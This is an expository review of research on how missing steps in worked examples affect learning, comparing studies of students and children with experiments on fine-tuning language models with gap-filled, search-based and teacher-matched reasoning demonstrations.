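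Since both groups in each experiment had the same number of missing steps, the benefit must have come from the order of those steps. In the university experiment, the fading group filled 66% of the gaps correctly and the other group 52%. Once the researchers adjusted for this difference, fading had almost no effect on the test. Students in the fading group seem to have benefited because the gaps came when they were better able to fill them.

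Renkl and colleagues also describe a 1999 experiment in which Robin Stark replaced parts of worked examples with question marks. Students tried to supply each missing part and then saw the correct version. They explained the examples to themselves better than students with complete examples, and applied the methods better to new problems. An earlier study by Fred Paas found no difference between complete and incomplete examples, though Paas had not set out to test this.

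With these deliberate gaps, unlike the steps that experts leave out by accident, the student can see that something is missing and later finds out what it was. An expert who writes "the last digits repeat every 4" gives the student neither a question mark where the step is missing nor a correction afterwards.

### Copying steps without knowing their purpose

A learner who doesn't know why a demonstration works may also copy too much of it. When children copy actions that obviously serve no purpose, psychologists call it overimitation. In a 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used the stick at the front to get the reward.

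When the box was opaque, both the chimpanzees and the children copied the whole routine. When it was transparent, they could see that a stick pushed into the top only hit a barrier. The chimpanzees then mostly skipped that action, but the children kept doing it.

Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil found in 2007 that children kept copying needless actions even after being trained to spot them and told to leave them out. The researchers argued that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be causes of the result. Other psychologists think the reason is social, and that children copy the routine because they see it as the proper way to do things. Ben Kenward, for example, found that preschoolers protested when a puppet left out an unnecessary action.

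Under either explanation, the children copy what the demonstrator did without a causal reason for each part. Older students do something similar with written examples. Chi and colleagues report that Kurt VanLehn analyzed systematic arithmetic errors from several thousand students and traced 85% of the errors to some kind of learning from examples. A child whose examples never involved borrowing might work out 42 − 17 as 35, because the smaller digit was subtracted from the larger in every example.

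Adding more actions to a demonstration won't prevent this kind of error if the reasons are still missing. The child needs to know to subtract the 7 from the 2 even though 7 is larger, and that borrowing makes this possible.

### What may not carry over to language models

These studies suggest what to look for in language models, but several of the processes behind their results have no close counterpart in supervised fine-tuning. For example, a confused student can ask a question or go back to the textbook, while a model in training only receives the next demonstration.

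Fine-tuning partly resembles Stark's exercise, because the model predicts each token of a solution before training corrects it, much as his students guessed a missing part before seeing it. But training corrects only the model's predictions of tokens that are in the demonstration. If the demonstration omits the list 7, 9, 3, 1, training never corrects the model's version of that list.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model also cannot explain the example to itself in writing, so it can recover missing steps only within the computation for the next token. Chi's stronger students recovered them in their commentary, which averaged 142 lines per example. Developers could ask a model to write explanations and include them in the training text, but the model would then be learning from a different, fuller demonstration.

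Models may make up for this by seeing more examples. Chi's students studied three and the students in the fading experiments worked through four or eight, while a model may train on thousands. Chi and colleagues distinguish between generalising from features that many examples share and generalising by explaining one example well. Fine-tuning on a large set gives a model much more opportunity to generalise from shared features. Thousands of one-line solutions with different bases might contain enough information for a model to learn how the length of the cycle depends on the base. But the model might learn only a shortcut, and the results of Yao and colleagues suggest that the number of examples needed can rise steeply as more steps go missing.

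Fine-tuning a model on demonstrations may closely parallel overimitation, the copying of unnecessary steps. A student can ignore an irrelevant remark in a worked example, and Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees could ignore the hole in the top of the box. But the training loss counts every token, whether or not the answer depends on it, so fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the teacher's habits along with the reasoning. Developers can exclude unnecessary tokens from the loss only if they know which ones they are.

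Expertise reversal is harder to apply to language models. The usual explanations are that people have limited working memory and lose motivation when they sit through familiar material. A language model can draw on all the earlier lines of a worked solution when it predicts the next one, and it doesn't lose interest. If detailed demonstrations hinder a capable model, the cause is probably something else, such as training that replaces a short method the model already uses well with a longer one.

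## The view that missing intermediate steps do the harm

If expert demonstrations mislead language models, the simplest explanation is that they skip steps the models can't supply. *Mind the Gap* takes this view, arguing that experts leave out whatever seems trivial to them and that models lack the background knowledge to fill it in. A solution can therefore be correct in every line, like the one to the dice problem, and still be poor training data.

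*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary pretraining text, which also leaves much of the reasoning unstated. A teacher model inserted "thoughts" at suitable points in the text, and the student, Llama-3-8B, learned to produce them. After the whole procedure, the student averaged 38% on difficult reasoning tests, compared with 12% when the researchers skipped this stage. But the procedure included an extra round of training in which another model judged the student's thoughts, so the improvement can't all be credited to filling gaps.

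### Defining a gap

*Mind the Gap* defines a thought leap using a completeness test on each pair of adjacent steps in a solution, counting the question as step zero. A pair passes if the move from one step to the next is sufficiently detailed and logically sound, and any pair that fails contains a thought leap. Repairing the leap means inserting steps until every new pair passes, including the pairs that join the new steps to the original ones.

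In the one-line solution to the last-digit problem, the pair made up of the question and the statement "the last digits repeat every 4" fails. Inserting the list 7, 9, 3, 1 between them fixes this. Read strictly, though, V compares only two neighbouring steps, and a step often depends on something several lines back. To get the final 9 from the remainder 2, for example, a reader still needs the list.

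V also doesn't depend on who is reading, though Chi's stronger students could explain lines that the weaker ones passed over. *Learning What to Learn* (2026) accounts for the learner by having a model score the "jumpiness" of each step, meaning how hard it would be for a small language model to follow. A separate score measures how much deleting the step would weaken the remaining argument for the answer.

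*Mind the Gap* acknowledges in its conference slides that a completeness test is difficult to design and that ideal completeness is "a theoretical concept". It gives no formula for V and instead treats ScaleQuestMath, a collection of about a million solutions generated by language models, as approximately complete. In practice, a gap is a place where a solution gives less detail than a ScaleQuestMath solution would.

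### Why small steps are easier to learn

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The string 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 contains three 1s, so its parity is 1. A demonstration can give only that answer, or it can also show the parity so far after each bit:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

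Each running value depends only on the previous value and the new bit. A 0 leaves the value unchanged and a 1 flips it, so there are only four cases to learn, and every demonstration includes several of them.

Learning from the answer alone is much harder. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so on random strings a rule that overlooks even one bit does no better than guessing. This is a problem for neural networks, which learn through many small adjustments that should each improve the predictions slightly. Memorising the answers won't work either, since there are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits.

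Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that intermediate steps can make such a task learnable. In their version, the answer is the parity of half the bits, and the learner doesn't know which half. The demonstrations give the parity of each pair of relevant bits, then of each group of four, and so on up to the answer. With these steps, the training a simple neural network needs grows only polynomially with the number of bits (no faster than a fixed power of it, such as its square or cube). Earlier theorists had shown that learning could fail without intermediate steps, but had not proved that it would succeed with them.

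The proof shows that, given enough intermediate steps, a network can efficiently learn not just parity but any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn some of these functions from answers alone.

Wies and colleagues also had to show that small errors wouldn't ruin a long chain. They proved that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step, measured when the earlier steps are correct. A network with a 0.1% chance of error at each of 50 steps will therefore get at most 5% of its answers wrong. But they assumed that the demonstrations include every step, so we can't use their theorem to work out how many steps an author could safely leave out.

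A model may also have learned the missing link from other text. In an example from Prystawski, Li and Goodman, a model that has read about France and Paris only in separate articles can work out the climate of France's capital by writing "Paris" first. In their experiments, models that chose their own intermediate steps did about as well as models that were given ideal ones. A skipped step should therefore do less harm if the model knows it from elsewhere and still writes it out.

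### What happens when half the steps are missing

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers on a mixture of parity demonstrations, some with all the running values and some with only the answer. When three-quarters of the demonstrations were complete, the models learned the task quickly. When fewer than about a third were complete, the models' most likely response was a guess without the running values, which was right half the time even after millions of examples. Even a small transformer can compute parity, so the difficulty lay in learning the rule from the data.

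The researchers then added demonstrations that skipped every second running value. For the string above, such a demonstration would give 1, 0, 1. Each value now depends on the previous one and two new bits, which makes eight cases instead of four. With 15-bit strings, the models did learn from these partial demonstrations, but later than from the complete ones. In one run, 35% of the demonstrations were partial and 10% were complete, and the model learned to solve the task by writing partial chains.

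The size of the jump matters, since skipping one value delayed learning, while skipping all of them made the task practically unlearnable for long strings. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty propose a general measure of what a chain of thought adds, based on how much it helps a learner tell competing rules apart. For instance, the one-line last-digit solution fits both the correct rule and the mistaken rule of adding 7 to the remainder, since 7 + 2 = 9. The list rules out the mistaken rule because it shows that a remainder of 1 gives 7, not 8.

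Training a model at every step can backfire if it requires a result too early. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a model that had to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. The model repeated an internal computation, and each repetition let it look one link further. When training also scored its answer after every repetition, the model learned to guess from superficial clues. After a single repetition, it was right about 65 to 70% of the time on 12-link paths, which it couldn't yet have followed. It failed on long paths even with many more repetitions. These steps were internal, so the result isn't evidence against writing steps out. If anything, a written solution that skips to its result also requires an answer too early.

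### Deleting steps on purpose

The most direct evidence in *Mind the Gap* comes from removing steps from good data. The researchers took MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 maths solutions, and treated each line as a step. They randomly removed one, two or three intermediate lines from each solution that had enough of them, and always kept the last line, which explains the answer. In the most extreme version, they kept only that line. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for 200 updates on each version and tested it every 10 updates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

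| Intermediate lines removed | Accuracy after 200 updates | Best accuracy in any test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.63% | 70.51% |
| One | 62.77% | 66.64% |
| Two | 60.35% | 61.79% |
| Three | 39.80% | 48.37% |
| All | 13.65% | 17.66% |

The researchers' main figure, a loss of up to 27.83%, is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between removing no lines and removing three, measured after the last update. It depends a lot on when training stops. With three lines removed, accuracy swung between 27% and 48% over the second half of training. Ten updates earlier, the loss would have been 41 points. Comparing the best results gives a loss of 22 points. In both columns, accuracy falls with each additional line removed.

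Random deletion is harsher than the way experts skip steps. Experts tend to drop the lines that are easiest to reconstruct, while random deletion is just as likely to remove the line that sets up the whole calculation. Grade-school solutions are also short, so removing three lines can leave very little. Models can learn well from some reasoning traces that developers have deliberately shortened. The experiment shows that gaps can do serious harm, but it probably overstates the harm done by a typical expert's omissions.

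It also raises a doubt about the explanation. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% on GSM8K when its prompt included four worked examples. Training on solutions with three lines missing seems to have made the model worse, though the comparison is rough because the trained models had no examples in their prompts. If the model had merely lacked the knowledge to bridge the gaps, it should have learned little from these solutions and kept its existing ability.

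A likely reason is that the model learned to skip steps itself. In the parity experiments, models gave full and short responses in about the same proportions as the training data. Tsilivis and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school problems and kept the working in only 5% of the solutions. The model's accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on full solutions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and training favours the successful ones. It soon wrote longer solutions and caught up, so it must have been able to do much of the working it had been leaving out.

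On this view, skipped steps harm a student model even when it could fill them in, because it learns to write as little as the expert does but can't do the missing work mentally, as the expert can.

### Filling the gaps with CoT-Bridge

To repair existing data, the researchers trained a model called CoT-Bridge to find and fill gaps. They took ScaleQuestMath solutions with at least six steps, left a fifth of them intact so that the model would also learn when to add nothing, and removed one to three steps from each of the others, but never the last step. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, on the resulting 588,000 examples, each of which paired a solution with the positions and text of any missing steps.

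On new solutions with steps removed, CoT-Bridge found 78% of the gaps, and 78% of the positions it flagged were real gaps. Qwen2.5-Instruct-72B, a general model about ten times larger, scored 34% on both measures when only prompted to do the task. However, the test used the same kind of artificial gap as the training data. Neither included steps that a human expert had skipped, paired with the expert's own account of them.

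The researchers then ran CoT-Bridge on MetaMathQA and on NuminaMath, a set of about 860,000 solutions from exams, competitions and online forums. CoT-Bridge added an average of nearly two steps per solution. The researchers fine-tuned two student models on the original and repaired data, and averaged the models' accuracy over six maths tests.

| Student and training data | Original | Filled by the untrained 72B model | Filled by CoT-Bridge |
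|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MetaMathQA | 33.09% | 31.11% | 34.44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NuminaMath | 43.87% | 48.41% | 49.74% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 42.55% | 44.82% | 45.91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 52.87% | 54.37% | 56.26% |

CoT-Bridge helped in all four cases. The largest gain averaged 5.87 points across six tests, but much of it came from one small test of 40 competition problems, on which accuracy rose by 15.63 points. The average gain on the other five tests was 3.92 points, which is still substantial.

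The benefit also persisted after reinforcement learning. The Qwen student trained on the repaired NuminaMath data then averaged 63.98%, compared with 60.88% for the one trained on the original. On a test of 500 harder problems, the student trained on repaired data led by 5.2 points at the start and 4.2 points after 270 updates. If the original solutions had only taught the student to skip steps it could already do, reinforcement learning might have closed the gap, as it did for Tsilivis and colleagues. The added steps may therefore also have taught the student something new.

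### Completeness or extra teaching

CoT-Bridge makes a solution more complete, but it also adds text from a mathematics model trained on hundreds of thousands of other solutions. Adding this text is a form of distillation, and it could help even if the original solution had no gaps.

The researchers partly addressed this by inserting steps at random positions. They trained a second version of the model to write a missing step at a given position, then chose positions without checking whether a step was missing there. For the Qwen student on NuminaMath, random insertion raised average accuracy by 0.64 points, compared with 3.39 for CoT-Bridge. Without the small competition test, random insertion lowered the average by about 0.7 points, while CoT-Bridge still raised it by more than 1.5.

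Other comparisons favour CoT-Bridge less clearly. On MetaMathQA, random insertion raised the Qwen student's score by 1.82 points, over half of CoT-Bridge's 3.36-point gain, though it didn't improve Llama's. When Llama trained on NuminaMath, random insertion raised its score on olympiad problems by 4.85 points, more than the 3.55 from CoT-Bridge. Some random positions will fall in real gaps, so these results don't rule out completeness as the cause. But they suggest that some of the benefit comes from the extra text, regardless of where it is inserted.

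Additions from the untrained 72B model lowered Llama's accuracy on MetaMathQA by nearly 2 points, so text from a larger model doesn't always help. On NuminaMath, the untrained model's additions raised Llama's accuracy by 4.54 points, most of the gain CoT-Bridge produced, even though it was much worse than CoT-Bridge at locating gaps in the artificial test. NuminaMath may have more gaps to fill, or its solutions may benefit more from any competent commentary.

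The researchers also removed the added steps from one part of the solution at a time. Opening steps set out the problem or a plan, middle steps supply calculations and links in the argument, and closing steps check or summarise the result. On MetaMathQA, removing the middle steps lowered the Qwen student's score by 1.80 points, while removing the opening or closing steps lowered it by less than 0.8. This fits the view, since skipped inferences should matter most in the middle.

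The NuminaMath results are harder to explain. Removing the added opening steps lowered accuracy by 2.37 points, removing the middle ones by 3.41, and removing the closing ones by 3.04. These losses total 8.82 points, but adding all the steps had raised accuracy by only 3.39. It's surprising that removing the closing steps would remove nearly the whole gain, since they made up just 2% of the additions, about one for every 28 solutions. Accuracy also fell by 1.22 points when the researchers removed the added steps that an automatic checker rated most likely to be wrong. Chance differences between training runs could account for much of this, in which case differences of a point or two elsewhere in the study are also uncertain.

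Evidence from hints given during problem solving suggests that added text helps only if its content is relevant. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a model solved problems from 13 of 32 families without help, 12 with random added text and 13 with generic advice. It solved problems from 20 families when given a correct outline of the intermediate goals, and from 19 when the outline included wrong intermediate answers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from knowing what to work out next. A step added to a training solution might help in the same way, by showing the student which quantity to look for.

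The deletion experiment adds no outside text, so the lost accuracy must come from the missing steps, but its gaps are artificial. CoT-Bridge fills gaps that authors really left, but it also adds another model's knowledge. A fairer test would have CoT-Bridge reword existing steps in one copy of the data and fill gaps in another, adding the same amount of text to both. Having the student rewrite the expert's solution would avoid the need for an outside teacher, but the student might be unable to fill the gaps that matter most.

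CoT-Bridge also raised the student's average accuracy, from 55.23% to 58.25%, when it filled gaps in demonstrations written by a language model, Qwen2.5-Instruct-72B. Language models evidently leave out useful steps too, or at least write solutions that another model can usefully expand. The researchers tested only students with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to larger ones.

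## The view that the missing part is the search for the solution

CoT-Bridge could add every small calculation to a solution and still not show how anyone found it. Some researchers think this is the more serious omission, because a polished solution leaves out the attempts, checks and reversals that produced it.

### Why a finished solution is hard to predict

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, illustrate the view with a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some points lie in a plane, with no three on the same line. A line rotates clockwise about one point until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and the process continues forever. The task is to determine whether the starting point and line can be chosen so that every point becomes a pivot infinitely often.

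The solution takes a few sentences. It starts with a line that has about half the points on each side. The line keeps this property as it turns, and in any direction there is essentially only one such line. Every point lies on such a line in some direction, so the turning line must eventually reach every point.

Only a handful of more than 600 contestants solved the problem. Most tried standard tools that didn't work, while those who succeeded experimented a lot with the geometry. Nothing in the question suggests halving the points, and the reason for it appears only later in the proof. A model that learns to write this solution from left to right has to produce the first sentence before anything in the text justifies it.

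Ordinary chain-of-thought training assumes that each step follows from the question and the steps before it. For hard problems, Xiang and colleagues propose a different order:

question → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, answer)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the steps of the published solution, and z₁ to z_K are thoughts the author had but left out. The paper calls the sequence of z's a Meta Chain-of-Thought. Without these thoughts, predicting s₁ from the question can be as hard as predicting an answer without any working. The paper makes an exception for simple problems such as school algebra, where textbook solutions mostly follow the order in which someone would solve them.

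Their explanation of what the z's contain starts from the observation that, for many hard problems, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. People can therefore propose an idea, check it, discard it if it fails and try again. The textbook prints only the attempt that passed, and fine-tuning trains the student to produce that attempt on the first try.

To show the gap in a language model, Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on NuminaMath and tested it on 500 competition problems. Training raised its accuracy from about 20% to 40% when it gave one answer to each problem. When it wrote 64 solutions to each, at least one had the right answer for nearly 85% of the problems. Reaching that figure in practice would require someone who knows the answer to pick the right attempt, and some attempts may have been lucky. But taking the most common answer also improved accuracy, and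 that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The researchers concede that larger models may learn to do the search internally, as advanced models seem to have done for grade-school problems.

These results show that searching helps, but not that a model learns to search by reading searches. As evidence for that, proponents of this view cite experiments with small models. Lehnert and colleagues trained some models on paths through mazes and others on a record of the search followed by the path. On small mazes, a model trained only on paths roughly matched a smaller one trained on searches, but it fell further behind as the mazes grew. Ye and colleagues inserted wrong steps into maths solutions, each followed by a marker for going back and then the correct step. Accuracy on hard problems rose from 78% to 94% in models with 124 million parameters.

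Xiang and colleagues had much less success with a larger model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on sequences of up to seven failed solutions followed by a correct one. The model learned to make more attempts at harder problems, averaging 5.84 at the hardest level and 2.45 at the easiest. But its accuracy improved by only 2%, which they attribute partly to the small amount of training data.

### Reconstructing the thoughts behind a text

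Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat web text in general as the compressed result of a longer thought process. Their model is

p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z)

where X is the text and Z is the thinking behind it. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict X alone. Theirs teaches it to write Z first and then predict X with Z in view. If X is "the last digits repeat every 4", then Z might contain the list 7, 9, 3, 1, which makes the 4 easy to predict.

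Since nobody recorded the writers' thoughts, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to guess them. They split each document into chunks of about eight sentences and asked the model for the background knowledge and reasoning behind each one. They then trained the student by ordinary next-token prediction. They randomly placed the thoughts either before the chunk, to teach the student to think and then write, or after it, to teach the student to infer thoughts from a text.

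The student, TinyLlama, had 1.1 billion parameters. Its training drew on the same 480 million tokens of mathematical web text in all but one of the conditions below. The exception used 8 billion tokens of fresh text. Every condition had the same total training budget.

| Training text | MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K (grade-school problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.74% | 5.76% |
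| 8 billion tokens of fresh text | 11.18% | 13.27% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.36% | 21.08% |
| Original text with thoughts | 25.38% | 33.59% |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks | 22.38% | 20.17% |

Adding thoughts helped more than adding nearly 17 times as much text. But in the last row, where the thoughts no longer accompanied the text they explained, the student still kept about 85% of the gain on competition problems and about half of the gain on grade-school ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from GPT-4o-mini's reasoning itself, whether or not it filled in what an author had left out.

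To reduce the dependence on a stronger model, Ruan and colleagues had the student write its own thoughts after an initial round of training on GPT-4o-mini's. For each chunk it wrote four candidates, and each received the weight

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

where q(Z | X) is the probability that the student would write those thoughts after seeing the text. The weight favours thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the text easy to predict, and it penalises thoughts that are merely obvious once the text is known. The researchers picked one candidate at random in proportion to the weights and trained a new model on the result. Accuracy on competition problems rose over three rounds, and the models did better than one that had spent the same amount of computation on the original text.

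Other researchers have obtained gains from similar methods. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports consistent improvements across model sizes with up to 100 billion training tokens. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues inserted rationales into ordinary web text and found that a small model learned as much as it would have from 1.80 times as much real text, compared with 1.48 times when the same documents were rephrased. A much larger model wrote the rationales, and they acknowledge that distillation could account for some of the advantage.

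However, the thoughts in these experiments need not contain any search. Ruan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for missing knowledge and step-by-step derivations, and their published examples are explanations with no failed attempts. Their results therefore support the view that the missing part is the skipped steps at least as well as they support the search view.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, tried to reconstruct the trial and error as well. They asked Gemma2-9B-it to write the hesitations, decisions and checks behind 150,000 scientific texts and 150,000 legal ones. They then trained the base model, Gemma2-9B, and tested it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It scored 65.8% before training, 67.3% after training on the scientific texts alone and 69.1% after training on those texts with the thoughts added. Thoughts behind legal texts also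 raised its score on science questions, from 66.2% to 68.3%, which suggests that the model learned something more general than the missing facts.

Even here, there is little search. In one published example, the thoughts behind a short algebra proof go straight to the right idea and then check it. A model that has already read the finished proof doesn't need to search for the solution.

### Former competitors write out their thinking

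People who have solved a problem themselves might provide a better record. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), Du, Kisačanin and colleagues tested this at the chip company Nvidia. They recruited former maths competitors, by then students, professors and engineers, to write detailed solutions to 50 competition-level problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the solutions and tested it on 256 problems from two American competitions, with 64 attempts at each.

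For the first version, the volunteers wrote out their thinking in great detail, often explaining more than a textbook would. The researchers told them not to copy the style of reasoning models, which are trained to write long, exploratory chains of thought. The second version divided each solution into labelled phases: restating the problem, trying a straightforward approach, running into an obstacle under the heading "But wait...", and trying another approach. The third added a section on special cases, a technique the researchers use with human students.

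Before the fourth version, the researchers noticed that the volunteers' solutions differed from those of reasoning models. A model might find that angles A and B of a triangle are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. People usually write a solution after they have solved the problem, so they tend to state the conclusion first and then support it. The researchers called this a "non-causal narrative that masks the actual discovery process". In the fourth version, they rearranged the steps into an order in which someone might have discovered them.

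For comparison, they also trained the same student on 50 traces from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, one for each problem.

| Training data | Average length in tokens | Accuracy of a single attempt | Accuracy of the most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, version 1 | 2,679 | 5.51% | 15.23% |
| Version 2: labelled phases | 2,840 | 5.04% | 13.28% |
| Version 3: special cases | 3,088 | 3.88% | 10.94% |
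| Version 4: order of discovery | 3,171 | 4.47% | 13.28% |
| Traces from the reasoning model | 3,444 | 19.29% | 33.59% |

Without fine-tuning, the student scored 5.38% when its prompt included 20 of the model's traces, so training on the human solutions left its accuracy roughly unchanged. Training on just 20 of the traces raised its accuracy to 17.10%, compared with 11.72% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger maths model that does not reason at length.

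The fourth version is a problem for the search view, because restoring the order of discovery should have helped. But the volunteers had already solved the problems, and the new order was only plausible. Like the surgeons who explained their decisions after an operation, they may have left out ideas they dropped within seconds. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people thinking aloud while they played an arithmetic game, and automatically turned the transcripts into maps of each person's search. Fine-tuning on recordings like these would be a fairer test of the search view than fine-tuning on another revision of a finished solution.

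### What the controls rule out

Du and colleagues also varied the model's traces to find out what made them effective. Each set again contained 50 traces.

| Traces used for training | Accuracy of a single attempt | Accuracy of the most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| Wrong final answers | 21.21% | 33.59% |
| Phrases such as "but wait" removed | 18.70% | 33.20% |
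| Ten problems, five traces each | 21.19% | 33.20% |
| Hardest problems only | 19.38% | 35.94% |
| Shorter traces (average 2,421 tokens) | 19.67% | 26.95% |
| Longer traces (average 7,898 tokens) | 22.25% | 37.11% |

The traces clearly didn't work by supplying correct answers. They also didn't depend on the phrases that reasoning models use when they change direction, which may be why adding a "But wait..." heading to the human solutions didn't help. But removing those phrases leaves the changes of direction in place, so this control provides little evidence about the search itself. Length can't explain the traces' advantage over the human solutions either, since the shorter traces were shorter than any version of those solutions and still worked far better on both measures.

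Fifty examples were evidently enough when a reasoning model wrote them, but a student might need more when the text is less familiar. Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview belong to the same model family, so imitating the traces may have required a smaller change in how the student wrote.

Du and colleagues suspect that using several volunteers was part of the problem, because each presented reasoning differently. When they had another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, edit the fourth version and add self-checks, accuracy rose to 7.82% with one prompt and 10.03% with another. This fits their explanation, but the editing also shortened the solutions and put them partly into a model's words. Solutions written by one person would have separated the effect of mixed styles from the effect of human writing.

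Consistency alone doesn't seem to be enough. The researchers also trained the student on thousands of solutions that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote when told to think aloud, doubt itself and try different approaches. The student's accuracy was about 12%. In another version, the model inserted mistakes from a wrong solution into a correct one and then corrected them, and the student scored 11.10%. Both sets of solutions had a uniform style and plenty of apparent hesitation, but the student scored well below the 19.29% it reached with the 50 traces, so if search is what matters, imitating its appearance is a poor substitute.

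Human text can be worse training data than model text even when search plays little part. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of training Gemma-2-2B on ordinary step-by-step solutions by people and by a larger Gemma model. Gemma-2-2B solved 17% of a set of competition problems after training on the human solutions, 23% after training on the larger model's correct solutions, and 19% after training on solutions with wrong answers. The human solutions were also less like what Gemma-2-2B would have written. Its loss at the start of training was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the larger model's correct ones.

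When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions without adding details, the smaller student's accuracy rose from 17% to 20%. The accuracy of a student with 9 billion parameters rose from 30% to 37%, higher than with the larger model's own solutions. So wording can account for a gap of several points. But familiar wording doesn't make up for bad reasoning. When Chandra and colleagues used solutions full of invented formulas, the smaller student's accuracy fell to 8%, even though the starting loss was only 0.59.

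The training settings in the Nvidia experiment may also have favoured the traces. Du and colleagues tested several settings on the 50 model traces and used the best for everything else. Training on the same traces gave much lower scores at other learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the model), with 6.52% at ten times the chosen rate and 8.53% at a tenth of it. Those scores are not far above the ones for human solutions, for which the researchers never tuned the settings. Doing so might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment can't show by how much.

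### Training with and without the search

None of these controls removed only the search from the reasoning model's traces. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with two games in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. In one, Countdown, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A simple program searched for solutions by following each line of play to its end before backing up. One small model trained on the whole search record, including dead ends, and another trained only on the successful path.

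The researchers gave both models the same amount of computation on new problems. The model trained on full searches used it to write one long search, and the other used it to make many separate attempts, of which only one had to be right. The model trained on full searches did better at Sudoku but worse at Countdown.

In Countdown, the model trained on the program's search records had copied the program's way of searching and tended to make many mistakes on the same problems. The other model had found more efficient strategies and usually needed fewer than ten attempts. Writing out every step also seems to have made the first model less likely to work anything out internally. When Qin and colleagues left one intermediate step out of the search records, the first model caught up with the other. Omitting a step improved the records here, although the previous view treats omissions as damage.

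The second model also searched, by making repeated attempts, so this result doesn't show that search is unnecessary. The model relied on an outside check to recognise success, which works in a game where anyone can verify the answer but not for most proofs.

The advantage shifted when both models then had reinforcement learning. The model trained on full searches improved substantially and discovered strategies that weren't in its training data. The other became more accurate on its first attempt but gained less from further attempts. A demonstrated search may therefore be most useful as a starting point for a student that will later practise and can improve on the demonstrator's way of searching.

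## The view that a demonstration must fit the learner

On a third view, whether a demonstration is complete depends on the learner, because one student can fill in a skipped step that another cannot. Developers should therefore choose or write each demonstration for the model that will learn from it, with steps, length and notation that suit that model. In a similar finding about people, called expertise reversal, guidance that helps novices hinders advanced learners.

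### Small students and strong teachers

The best-known evidence comes from Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They fine-tuned ten student models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to competition problems. They first compared training on long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, which included reflection and changes of direction, with training on short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They then compared solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters with those from a teacher with 3 billion. The table gives each student's average accuracy (%) on five maths tests.

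| Student | Short solutions | Long traces | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
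| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 57.6 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and all five larger ones did better with long traces. The effect of teacher size is less clear. Only the three smallest students learned more from the small teacher, and for one of them the difference was 0.8 points. One of the five tests has just 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises a student's average by 0.7 points.

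The effect of a student model's size may partly reflect its knowledge of the subject. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, lost much less from long traces than the general model of the same size. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students struggle because they have too little subject knowledge, which would explain why they can't follow a strong teacher's reasoning when it assumes that knowledge.

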